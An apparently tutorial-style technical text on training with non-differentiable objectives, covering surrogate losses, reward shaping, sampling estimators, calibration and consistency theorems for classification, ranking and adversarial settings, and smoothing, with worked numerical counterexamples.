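# Workarounds for non-differentiable training losses, and how reward shaping and other substitutes can change the optimum

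## Losses without useful gradients, and three kinds of workaround

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is a search for parameter values that score well on some measure. The measure is called a loss if lower scores are better and a reward if higher scores are better. For large neural networks, the search almost always follows the gradient of the measure, which works only if the score changes smoothly as the parameters change. Many measures that people care about do not change smoothly. For example, a label is right or wrong, a program passes or fails its tests, and a game is won or lost. Practitioners therefore often train on an easier measure and hope that a model that does well on it also does well on the one they care about.

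The original objective is the loss or reward whose best solution we want. The training objective is the loss or reward that the optimiser receives, which may differ. An optimum is any solution that scores best on a given objective within a given model class. A model class is the set of functions or policies that the model can represent. For example, the best straight line through some data and the best curve through the same data are optima for different model classes.

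Gradient descent itself is short enough to give in full. Start from some parameters θ₀. Compute the gradient ∇L(θ), the list of slopes of the loss L, one for each parameter. Take a small step against it, and repeat:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁)

Here η is the step size. Scardapane (2024), in the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland*, shows that the update moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, at least very close to the current point. The rule uses only the local slope of the loss, so where the slope is zero the parameters don't change, however bad the model is.

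### Where the gradient goes missing

The error rate is the standard example of a loss without a useful gradient. Suppose a classifier outputs a number whose sign decides the label, and it mislabels 80 of 1,000 images. A very small change to one parameter shifts all the outputs a little, but almost certainly none of them crosses zero, so the count is still 80. As a function of the parameters, this "zero-one loss" is flat except for sudden jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and gradient descent, as Scardapane notes, never leaves its starting point. Minimising the loss without gradients is also difficult. Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that doing so exactly is NP-hard even for linear rules, which means that nobody knows a fast general algorithm for it.

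"Non-differentiable" is a slightly misleading term. Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a step function has a derivative almost everywhere, but the derivative is zero, so it gives neither a direction nor a distance to move. They call such functions non-differentiable anyway. A function can also fail the strict definition and cause no trouble. The absolute value has a kink at zero, but a search from a random starting point will practically never land exactly there, and the slope exists on both sides. The rectified linear unit, a common building block of neural networks that outputs max(0, x), has the same kind of kink, but its flat left half is what hinders training.

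Flat steps also occur inside a model's computation. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, list rounding, comparison, indexing and sorting among the operations for which standard software returns zero gradients. A network whose weights must be rounded therefore gets a zero gradient through the rounding step. Text generation has a related problem, because a language model draws each word from a probability distribution over a finite vocabulary, and the chosen word can't change by a small amount, as a derivative requires.

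Some scores have no formula. Heidelberg University's tutorial *Taming Wild Reward Functions* gives the example of ratings from human users, alongside BLEU, a translation score based on overlapping phrases, which has a formula but no usable derivative. Jaeger and Geiger mention a program's running time, which can be measured but depends on the physical machine. Gradient descent also can't use the result of a unit test, a small automatic check that a program gives the expected output.

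### Policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that works with scores of this sort. An agent acts in an environment, step by step, and receives rewards. The usual formal model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to predicting the future.

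A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. A stochastic policy assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in state s. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode, possibly discounted over time:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) follows the standard formulation of reinforcement learning, in which the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected discounted return. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, an action is the next word or piece of a word, and often the only reward comes at the end.

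The discount factor is a small example of a changed objective. Jaeger and Geiger explain that practitioners use it because very long horizons are hard to optimise, but that it biases the solution. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. An agent choosing between one point now and two points in 100 steps would therefore take the one point to maximise its discounted return, even though waiting would earn more total points.

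### A missing derivative is not a missing signal

People often run together two complaints about rewards: that a reward has no derivative, and that it hardly ever arrives. The remedies are different.

Reinforcement learning handles the missing derivative by sampling. Grosse and Ba, in their lecture slides *CSC421/2516 Lecture 20*, illustrate this with handwritten digits. The model sees an image, draws a digit at random from its own predicted probabilities, and receives 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. For any single guess the reward is all or nothing. The expected reward, however, is the probability of guessing right, and that varies smoothly with the parameters. For one image s its gradient is

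Σₐ R(s, a) ∇π(a|s)

where R(s, a) is the reward for guess a. The derivative falls entirely on the policy. The reward enters only as a number, so a human judge or a stopwatch can supply it.

Sampling alone does not help when the reward is sparse, meaning zero except at rare events such as finishing the task. Jaeger and Geiger imagine an untrained policy playing chess against a grandmaster-strength program, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Random moves lose every game, so all the data carry the same reward and every action looks equally bad. A slightly better move does not change the reward unless it leads to a win.

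GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular method for training language models, can also fail to produce a useful gradient. It draws a group of answers to one prompt and scores each by its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer is wrong, the rewards are all equal and the prompt contributes nothing. If a model answers correctly one time in a hundred, a group of 4 answers will contain at least one correct answer about 4% of the time, and a group of 128 about 72% of the time. The expected reward has the same gradient in both cases, but the smaller group rarely provides any information about it. For small models meant to run on personal devices, *GHPO* (2025) estimates that over half of a training set would probably yield no reward.

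In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained on a single graphics processor with room for only four answers per group. A reward for matching the reference answer exactly produced no learning signal, so they switched to a graded score for word overlap, which allowed training to proceed. This fixed the sparsity by changing the objective, since a wrong answer that shares words with the right one now earns part of the reward.

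Reward shaping means adding extra reward terms to make learning easier. Wiewiora (2017), in the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*, traces the idea to animal training and describes its purpose as more frequent feedback, especially early on. Shaping does not always work. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a small language model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a named tip, with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never found the path, so plain reinforcement learning made no progress. They then rewarded each intermediate step according to how much it improved a second model's chance of finishing. They tried second models that solved the task 65% or 85% of the time, which made the extra reward non-zero for roughly half of the steps or more. The trained model still failed, and its answers often decayed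 into repeated characters.

Mixing in easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, worked without any change to the right-or-wrong reward. Graphs with two branches of five nodes did not help, nor did graphs with five branches of two nodes. This is one small model on one toy task, so it is weak evidence against shaping in general. But it shows that the fix for a sparse reward is sometimes different data rather than a different reward.

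### Three kinds of workaround

The available methods differ in what they leave alone.

- Change the objective. A surrogate loss replaces the error rate with a curve that has a slope; smoothing replaces a function with its average over random disturbances; a penalty adds a cost for unwanted behaviour; reward shaping adds reward.
- Keep the objective and estimate its gradient by sampling. The score-function estimator does this for any expected score, and *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) summarises the bargain: under suitable conditions the estimate is right on average, but it can be very noisy.
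- Keep the computation and substitute a false gradient. The straight-through estimator runs a step function forwards and treats it as smooth when computing gradients, which, as *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes, makes the estimate biased.

The hinge loss is a surrogate that restores the slope. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a model output f, it is max(0, 1 − yf). A badly wrong output has a higher loss than a slightly wrong one, so a small improvement lowers the loss even if the predicted label stays the same. Smoothing a step function also gives it a slope. *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (2024) defines the smoothed function as the average of f(x + ε) over random noise ε. Near the step, some of the noisy inputs fall on each side, and the proportions shift gradually as x moves, so the average changes gradually too.

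These categories overlap. The digit example keeps the right-or-wrong reward, but it also replaces a classifier that gives one definite answer with one that samples its answer, and it counts expected errors instead of actual ones. Real training runs also combine methods. For example, a sampling estimator can be applied to a shaped reward, but it then estimates the gradient of that shaped reward and does not correct any flaws in it.

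### How a substitute can fail

Slides from a 2025 University of Edinburgh course warn that adding bonuses to a reward can change the optimal behaviour. Their example is chess, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and bonuses of 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. Suppose the agent can force checkmate now, for a return of 1. It could instead capture the queen and five pawns first, which earns 1.0 in bonuses but reduces its chance of winning to 60%, with a loss otherwise. The expected return from capturing the pieces first is 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, so a perfect optimiser would give up a certain win.

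Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a family of added rewards, called potential-based shaping, that preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve it without further knowledge of the environment.

In other cases the optimum would stay where it was for an unlimited model, but moves for the model class in use. Jaeger and Geiger derive the usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, by starting from expected accuracy and replacing the probability of each correct label with its logarithm. They argue that the logarithm is monotonic and so does not shift the optimum. That is correct for a model that can give probability 1 to every correct label, since both objectives are then at their best. It need not hold for a more limited one. Imagine a two-label problem with three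 images and a model class containing just two classifiers:

| | Probability given to the correct label, image by image | Images right | Average cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 2 of 3 | 1.61 |
| Classifier B | 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 of 3 | 0.78 |

Classifier A has higher accuracy and higher expected accuracy, but cross-entropy selects B because A's one confident mistake adds so much to its loss. The example is artificial, but the problem is general. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) traces the standard guarantee for calibrated surrogates to the assumption that the search covers practically every function. Calibrated surrogates are losses whose minimiser at each single input also minimises the original loss. For linear classifiers, *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025)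 proves that minimising such a surrogate can give essentially arbitrarily wrong results, even when the best classifier of all is linear.

The optimum can also stay the same while the search stops somewhere else. The loss of any non-trivial neural network has many hills and valleys, and on such a loss gradient descent is only guaranteed in theory to reach a point of zero slope. Scardapane adds that in practice these searches still seem to end at good solutions. The star graph is the extreme exception. Finding the path was already the optimum of the right-or-wrong reward, but the model never got away from its starting point. False gradients add another risk because their steps may not follow the slope of the original loss.

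These failures call for different responses. If the optimum has moved, a bigger model and a longer search may only get closer to the wrong solution. If the model class is too limited, a bigger model may be enough. If the search is the problem, changing the objective can be right, because the optimiser may find a better solution by reaching a slightly wrong target than by falling short of the correct one.

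A solution to the modified problem may or may not solve the original one. Klassen (2016), in slides on the paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, describes learning a policy on a modified reward and then using it on the original problem, "with varying results". The training score cannot show whether a model solves the original problem, because it measures success on the modified one. Finding out requires evaluating the trained model on the original objective. This needs no gradient, since one can count a finished model's errors, run the unit tests or play out the games.

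## Proofs about surrogate losses in classification and ranking

Binary classification has the most complete theory of when a surrogate loss keeps the right optimum. There, if the model class is unlimited, a simple test of the surrogate's shape determines whether minimising it also minimises the error rate. The guarantee weakens when the model class is limited. With more than two labels, rankings, or inputs that an attacker can alter, some natural surrogates fail even when the model class is unlimited.

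### Margins and four surrogates

As before, the label y is +1 or −1, and the sign of the model's score f(x) is the predicted label. The margin is the product m = y·f(x). It is positive when the prediction is right, and its size shows how far the score is from the boundary between the labels. In terms of the margin, the zero-one loss (0-1 loss for short) is 1 at or below zero and 0 above. A margin-based surrogate replaces this step with some other function φ(m):

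| Loss | Formula | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if m ≤ 0, else 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | e⁻ᵐ | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

All four surrogates are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it. If the score is also linear in the model's parameters, the average loss is convex in those parameters, and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not a global one. Unlike the other three, squared loss rises again beyond a margin of 1, so a correct prediction with a margin of 3 has the same loss as a wrong one with a margin of −1.

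### The slope condition

Consider a single input whose label is +1 with probability η. A score of a has the expected surrogate loss

C(a) = η φ(a) + (1 − η) φ(−a)

A loss φ is calibrated if, for every η other than 1/2, scores of the wrong sign cannot get C as low as scores of the right sign can. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006) that a convex φ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there.

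One direction of the proof uses the slope of C at a = 0, which is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If the positive label is more likely and φ′(0) is negative, this slope is negative, so raising the score slightly above zero lowers the expected loss. Because C is convex, every score at or below zero has a higher expected loss than that slightly positive score. The same argument works in reverse when the negative label is more likely.

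All four surrogates pass the test, although their best scores differ. At η = 0.7, the best score is 1 under hinge loss, 0.85 under logistic loss, 0.42 under exponential loss and 0.4 under squared loss. The last three scores vary with η, so one can recover the label's probability from them. The hinge score is 1 for any η above one half, so it only shows which label is more likely.

A convex loss that always decreases can still fail if it is not differentiable at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e⁻²ᵐ for negative margins and e⁻ᵐ for positive ones. With η = 0.6, moving the score in either direction from zero raises the expected loss, so the best score is exactly zero. The same is true for every η between 1/3 and 2/3, so even a perfectly trained model would not indicate which label is more likely at any of these inputs.

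### From surrogate loss to error rate

Training rarely reaches an exact minimum, so it helps to know how much error a nearly optimal surrogate loss allows. Define the excess error as the error rate minus the lowest rate that any classifier could achieve, and the excess surrogate risk in the same way for the average surrogate loss. The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate risk

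For a convex calibrated loss, ψ(θ) is φ(0) minus the lowest value of C at η = (1 + θ)/2. At a given input, predicting the less likely label adds |2η − 1| to the error rate. Among scores that make this mistake, zero has the lowest expected surrogate loss, so the mistake adds at least ψ(|2η − 1|) to the surrogate risk at that input. Averaging over inputs then gives the theorem, because ψ is convex, so ψ of an average is at most the average of ψ.

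ψ(θ) is θ for hinge loss, θ² for squared loss and 1 − √(1 − θ²) for exponential loss. An excess surrogate risk of 0.01 therefore limits the excess error to 0.01 under hinge loss, 0.1 under squared loss and 0.14 under exponential loss.

For example, suppose the positive label has probability 0.55 at every input, so always predicting the negative label adds 0.1 to the lowest possible error rate. Under squared loss, the lowest possible risk is 0.99 and a score of zero has a risk of 1. A score just below zero therefore predicts the less likely label everywhere, but its risk is only about 0.01 above the minimum. Under hinge loss, the lowest possible risk is 0.9, and the same score has a risk about 0.1 above it. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that no bound tighter than theirs holds for all data distributions.

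This does not make hinge loss ten times better in practice, because an excess of 0.01 may be harder to reach under one loss than under another, and the worst case occurs only when the two labels are almost equally likely. If the likelier label has probability at least 0.75 at every input, a squared-loss excess of 0.01 implies an excess error of at most 0.02. Bartlett and colleagues proved a general version of this improvement for data with little label noise.

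Smooth losses nonetheless typically have square-root bounds. Zhong's thesis *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), which builds on papers with Awasthi, Mao and Mohri, proves that the square-root rate holds near zero for smooth margin-based surrogates under mild assumptions. Hinge loss avoids this rate because it is linear around zero. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) aims for smooth losses with linear bounds.

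A surrogate loss is consistent if the excess error shrinks to zero whenever the excess surrogate risk does. For margin losses in binary classification, this holds exactly when the loss is calibrated. But the proof chooses the best score at each input separately, so it needs an unrestricted model class.

### A straight line through four points

Take four points on a line. The points 0 and 1 have the label minus, and the points 2 and 20 have the label plus. A cut at 1.5 separates them without error. Now fit a straight line to the labels by least squares, which is the same as minimising squared loss over linear scores. The fitted line is

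f(x) = 0.077 (x − 5.75)

It crosses zero at 5.75, so it misclassifies the point 2. Its scores at the four points are −0.44, −0.37, −0.29 and 1.10.

The distant point causes the error. A line steep enough to score −1 at the point 1 and +1 at the point 2 would score 37 at the point 20, where the squared loss would be 1,296 even though the point is classified correctly. Among lines that cross zero at 1.5, the lowest average squared loss is 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the least-squares line. More data of the same kind or a better optimiser would not help, because the least-squares line is already the exact optimum.

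Either of two changes would fix this. One is to replace the line with a cubic curve, which can pass through all four labels, so the squared loss falls to zero and every prediction is on the right side. The other is to keep the line and switch to hinge loss. The steep line then has zero loss, and any line with zero hinge loss classifies every point correctly. Minimizing squared loss over linear scores fails even though squared loss is calibrated and some linear score classifies every point correctly.

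*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) states that when some linear classifier makes no errors, minimizing any calibrated convex loss produces such a classifier. The four points are a counterexample, but the statement is correct for losses that never rise as the margin grows, such as hinge and logistic loss.

### No convex loss is safe for linear classifiers

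Hinge loss has its own bad cases. The central example of Ben-David and colleagues also lies on a line. With 1,000 points it could look like this:

| Position | Label | Number of points |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | plus | 50 |
| −0.01 | minus | 450 |
| 0.01 | plus | 450 |
| 1 | minus | 50 |

Predicting plus to the right of zero gets 900 points right. If the score is w·x, increasing w from 0 raises the margin of each of the 900 near points by only a hundredth as much as it lowers the margin of each of the 100 far points. The far points therefore dominate the slope of the average loss at w = 0. Under every calibrated convex loss, the w that minimizes the loss is negative, and the resulting classifier gets 900 points wrong. Ben-David and colleagues show that moving the near points closer to zero and making the far points rarer can push the error rate of the surrogate's optimum toward 100% while the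 best linear classifier's error approaches zero.

The example depends on points extremely close to the boundary. Suppose instead that the inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, and that some linear classifier puts all but a fraction ν of them on the correct side of the boundary and at least M away from it. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the minimiser of hinge loss then has an error rate below ν(1/M + 1). With ν = 1% and M = 0.1, that is 11%. They also prove that every convex loss has a worst case at least half as bad, here 5.5%, so no convex loss can have a guarantee more than twice as good as that of hinge loss. For small M, the worst-case error rate grows with the square of 1/M for squared hinge loss and exponentially in 1/M for exponential loss, up to a fixed cap in each proof.

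These worst cases show that when a model cannot fit everything, the surrogate determines which errors it makes, much as the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE (the score-function estimator) can matter in training language models. They do not predict what happens on ordinary data. One reason to accept the risk is that a convex loss is usually easy to minimise, whereas the error rate is hard to minimise directly.

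### Label noise and boosting

Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple ones, and many boosting methods in effect minimise a convex loss of the vote's margin. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that a small amount of random label noise can ruin such methods. Their data set has four examples, all with the label plus:

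- one at (1, 0), which is easy to classify with a large margin
- two identical ones at (γ, −γ), which they call the penalisers
- one at (γ, 5γ), which they call the puller

Here γ is a small positive number. The two simple classifiers are the two coordinates, so the vote is α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. Putting all the weight on the first coordinate classifies every example correctly.

If each label is flipped independently with some fixed probability below one half, the flipped version of the example at (1, 0) incurs a high loss when α₁ is large, because the vote is then confidently wrong on it. With α₁ limited in this way, the three small examples mostly determine α₂. The puller has a second coordinate of 5γ, against −γ for each penaliser, so it outweighs them both and drives α₂ up until the penalisers get negative scores. With logistic loss, 10% noise and γ = 0.01, the loss is lowest at α₁ ≈ 2.3 and α₂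 ≈ 19. The penalisers then score about −0.16, so the vote misclassifies two of the four examples.

Long and Servedio proved that for every convex loss in a broad family and every noise rate below one half, some γ produces this 50% error. Stopping training early does not prevent this error, and limiting the total weight in advance still leaves an error arbitrarily close to 50%. They also ran three boosting methods for 100 rounds on a related construction with yes-or-no classifiers and 10% label noise. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost.

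None of this contradicts the consistency theorem. The correct label is plus for every example in this data set, and it remains the more likely label after the noise, so a model that could represent any function would give every example the same positive score. Adding a constant term to the vote would be enough to make this possible. Long and Servedio explain that consistency proofs for boosting typically assume that the weighted votes can reach as low a loss as any function could.

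Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the linear model class causes the failure, not the loss or the algorithm. A richer class does remove the problem. But the linear class here contains a perfect classifier, and minimising the error rate directly within that class would find it, even with noisy labels. The failure requires both a convex surrogate and a limited class, so changing either can fix it. Long and Servedio point to boosting methods that build branching programs instead of weighted votes and provably tolerate this noise.

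### Guarantees for limited model classes

The bounds in Zhong's thesis compare a model with the best one in its own class instead of the best of all functions. They contain an extra term called the minimizability gap. To compute it for a loss, take the lowest average loss that any single model in the class achieves. Then find the lowest loss that the class can achieve at each input separately, allowing a different model for each, and average those values. The gap is the difference between the two averages. The bound has the form

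ψ(excess error in the class + gap for 0-1 loss) ≤ excess surrogate risk in the class + gap for the surrogate

In the four-point example, the best line has an average squared loss of 0.596. For any one point, some line fits its label exactly, so the average of the separate minima is zero and the gap between the two is 0.596. The gap for 0-1 loss is zero because one line classifies all four points correctly. Even at the optimum of squared loss, the bound therefore allows an excess error of up to √0.596, or about 0.77. The actual excess error is 0.25, so the bound holds but is too loose to rule out the mistake.

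For the standard surrogates, the gap is zero with an unlimited class, which recovers the earlier theorem. *Linear-Core Surrogates* notes that the gap is never larger, and usually smaller, than the approximation error, which is the difference between the best loss in the class and the best loss overall. Zhong gives explicit bounds for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer, and recommends comparing the gaps when choosing a surrogate. This comparison is difficult in practice because the gap depends on the unknown data distribution and, as Zhong acknowledges, one cannot hope to estimate it.

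### Three labels and a tie

With more than two labels, a natural surrogate can fail without any limit on the model. A multiclass model gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. The Crammer-Singer loss extends hinge loss to this setting:

max(0, 1 − (score of the correct class − highest score among the other classes))

Suppose that at some input the three classes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Giving all three the same score produces a loss of 1, whichever class is correct. Scoring the first class 1 higher than the other two produces a loss of 0 with probability 0.4 and a loss of 2 with probability 0.6, so the average loss is 1.2, which is worse than the tie.

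No other scores give a lower expected loss than the tie. Suppose the highest-scoring class has probability p and its score exceeds the runner-up's by t. The loss is at least 1 − t if that class is correct and at least 1 + t if another class is. The expected loss is therefore at least 1 + (1 − 2p)t, which is never below 1 when p is at most one half. So whenever no class has a probability above one half, a tie is optimal, and the model's prediction depends on an arbitrary rule for breaking it. In the example, breaking the tie at random would give the wrong class 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always predicting the likeliest class. With two labels this extra error cannot occur, because one of them always has a probability of at least one half.

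Zhong proves that no useful bound exists in general for losses of this type that use a convex function such as the hinge. There is also no useful bound for Weston and Watkins's variant, which sums hinge losses over the competing classes. Useful bounds do exist for Lee, Lin and Wahba's version, which forces the scores to sum to zero, and for cross-entropy, whose best scores reproduce the class probabilities.

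The Crammer-Singer loss can still be useful. Zhong proves bounds for losses of its type when the model class contains a classifier that makes no errors. Zhong also cites 2013 experiments by Long and Servedio in which some losses with a guarantee only for the model class in use performed significantly better than one with a guarantee only for unlimited models.

### Ranking, and the price of enough outputs

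In theory, every task with a finite number of outcomes and predictions has a calibrated convex surrogate. *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses* (Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Ramaswamy and Agarwal designed. For n possible outcomes, the model has n − 1 outputs, and squared loss trains each to match the probability of one outcome. The last probability is one minus the sum of the others. A rule called the link then picks the prediction with the lowest expected task loss. For the three-class example, the outputs would be 0.4 and 0.3, and the link would choose the first class.

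A convex surrogate may need many outputs to be consistent. If an outcome is a complete ordering of ten items, there are 3,628,800 possible outcomes. Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates*, derive lower bounds on the number of outputs a consistent convex surrogate needs. They observe that this number easily becomes intractable in tasks with structured predictions or very many labels, which forces practitioners to give up consistency for speed.

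Ranking systems commonly economise by giving each item one score and sorting. A surrogate then penalises pairs in the wrong order, for example by applying logistic loss to the difference between two scores. Suppose 100 people rank three items:

| Ranking, best first | People |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 55 |
| B, C, A | 40 |
| C, B, A | 5 |

The original objective is the number of pairs on which the system's ordering disagrees with that of a randomly chosen person. Majorities prefer A to B (55%), A to C (55%) and B to C (95%), so the best ordering is A, B, C, with 0.95 disagreements on average. Minimizing squared loss on the score differences gives B a score of 0.27, A a score of 0.07 and C a score of −0.33. The resulting ordering is B, A, C, with 1.05 disagreements on average. Logistic loss also puts B first.

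The surrogate fails in this example because the large majority for B over C raises B's single score, which also decides the comparison with A. This happens even though the scores are unbounded and the majority preferences contain no cycle. With a separate output for each pair, squared loss would recover the three percentages, and a link could then choose the ordering with the fewest disagreements. Ten items would need 45 outputs, which is manageable, although finding the best ordering can be hard. Khurana and colleagues also study a surrogate with relatively few outputs for ranking tasks in information retrieval, and shorten an earlier proof that it is calibrated.

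### Correct at the optimum, wrong next to it

Khurana and colleagues start from indirect elicitation, a condition that is easier to check than calibration. It requires only that the link turn every exact minimiser of the surrogate into a best prediction. Finocchiaro and colleagues had shown that every consistent surrogate must satisfy it. Calibration also requires that scores close to the minimum lead to best predictions, which matters because real training stops close to a minimum rather than exactly on it.

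A link, the rule that turns a model's output into a decision, can be correct at every exact minimum of a surrogate loss but wrong very close to one. Suppose a model can predict plus, predict minus or abstain, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 1/4 for abstaining. Abstaining is best when the probability of plus is between 1/4 and 3/4. Khurana and colleagues use the surrogate (1 − uy)² + |u|, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is the model's output. This surrogate has a sharp point at u = 0, and the best u is exactly zero over that same range of probabilities, so a link that abstains only at zero is correct at every exact minimum. But for a coin-flip label, an output of 0.001 is within about 0.001 of the lowest surrogate loss, and the link turns it into a prediction of plus, which has an expected loss of 1/2, twice that of abstaining. Moving the link's thresholds does not help, because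 any other link is wrong at some exact minimum.

Khurana and colleagues prove that indirect elicitation implies calibration for a differentiable convex surrogate with a single output, provided that the loss for each label has a bounded, non-empty set of minimisers. That condition excludes some common losses, including the squared hinge. They use this result to construct a differentiable convex surrogate with one output for predicting ordered categories, such as ratings from 1 to 3.

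With two outputs, the implication fails. Their counterexample has three labels and two possible predictions. The first prediction always costs 1, and the second costs 2, 1 or 0, depending on the label. The surrogate losses for the three labels are

L₁ = u₁² + u₁ + u₂² + 2u₂

L₂ = 2u₁² + u₁ + 2u₂² + 2u₂

L₃ = 3u₁² − u₁ + u₂² − 2u₂

These surrogate losses are smooth and bowl-shaped. If the label probabilities are (0, 0.5, 0.5), the best output is (0, 0), and the second prediction is better than the first, with an expected target loss of 0.5 against 1. If they are (0.51, 0, 0.49), the best output is about (−0.005, −0.02), and the first prediction is slightly better, with 1 against 1.02. The link must therefore map an output very close to the origin to the first prediction. If a model produces that output when the probabilities are (0, 0.5, 0.5), its surrogate loss is within 0.001 of the minimum,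 but its expected target loss is 0.5 above the minimum. Moving the second set of probabilities closer to (0.5, 0, 0.5) brings its best output arbitrarily close to the origin, so no link can separate the two cases.

Khurana and colleagues propose a stronger condition, called strong indirect elicitation. It requires that if two sets of label probabilities share a best output, they also share exactly the same best predictions. The counterexample violates this, because (0.5, 0, 0.5) also has its best output at the origin but makes the two predictions equally good. The stronger condition guarantees calibration for convex differentiable surrogates with any number of outputs, under the same assumption about minimisers. If the losses are also strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola, the condition is also necessary for calibration.

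### Inputs that an attacker can alter

Robust classification has a stricter original objective, in which a prediction counts as an error if an attacker can make it wrong by moving the input up to a small fixed distance. The usual surrogate is an ordinary margin loss evaluated at the worst point within that distance.

Meunier and colleagues prove that no convex margin loss is calibrated for this objective. The problem occurs at inputs where the two labels are equally likely. A classifier that gives the same prediction throughout the attacker's range is wrong half the time, which is the best possible rate. If the scores instead alternate between 0.001 and −0.001 within that range, the attacker can reach a wrong prediction whichever label is correct, so the error rate is 100%. Yet their hinge loss is 1.001, close to the minimum of 1. The same problem arises for any convex margin loss φ, because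 the average of φ(a) and φ(−a) is never below φ(0), so a score of zero is always among the best when the labels are equally likely.

A non-convex loss can penalize scores near zero more heavily than confident scores. The shifted sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(m − τ)), with τ = 1, is 0.73 at a score of zero for either label, while a constant score of 5 gives an average loss of 0.51 when the labels are equally likely. Meunier and colleagues prove that this loss is calibrated under attack, but gradient descent on it lacks the guarantee that comes with a convex loss.

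Calibration also guarantees less here than in ordinary classification, because the attacker's ranges around nearby inputs overlap and the best score for each input cannot be chosen separately. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) proves that a loss can be calibrated under attack without being consistent, which corrects a claim in a 2020 conference paper. It also states that no continuous surrogate is consistent in this setting without assumptions about the data.

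That last statement does not hold for every version of the problem. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) shows that a loss φ is consistent under attack if some score a makes the average of φ(a) and φ(−a) lower than φ(0). The shifted sigmoid and the ramp-shaped ρ-margin loss meet this condition, but no convex loss can. Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Awasthi and colleagues count a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels, and Meunier and colleagues object that this convention makes even ordinary convex losses inconsistent without an attacker.

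The negative results matter most where the classes overlap. Meunier and colleagues prove that if some classifier makes no errors even under attack, every margin loss calibrated for ordinary classification is also consistent under attack. For harder data, Zhong designed smooth surrogates with proven bounds. On standard image data sets, these losses gave higher accuracy than TRADES, a leading method for training robust classifiers, on both attacked and unaltered images.

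## Smoothed objectives, penalties and substituted gradients

A surrogate loss needs a correct label for every example to compare with the model's output. A game result, a unit test or a human rating provides only a score. In these cases, practitioners use smoothing, sampling or substituted gradients, and they often add a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference. Of these methods, only sampling always leaves the optimum of the original expected score unchanged.

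### Smoothing and wide peaks

Smoothing averages a reward over random noise σε, where ε is a standard Gaussian variable and σ is the width of the noise. Suppose a model has one parameter x, and its reward is 1.0 for x between 0 and 0.1, 0.6 for x between 1 and 2, and zero everywhere else. Any x between 0 and 0.1 is optimal, but gradient ascent cannot find it because the reward is flat within each interval.

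With σ = 0.3, the smoothed reward has two peaks and a nonzero slope almost everywhere. At x = 0.05, the middle of the narrow interval, only about 13% of the noisy points stay inside it, so the smoothed reward is 0.13. At x = 1.5, about 90% stay inside the wide interval, so the smoothed reward is 0.54. Smoothing has moved the optimum from a region where the actual reward is 1.0 to one where it is 0.6.

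After smoothing, the narrow peak is higher only if σ is below about 0.06. But with σ = 0.05, a search starting at x = 0.5 is eight standard deviations from the nearest reward, and fewer than one noisy point in a quadrillion would receive any. The smoothed function then has the right optimum, but near the starting point it is in practice as flat as the original.

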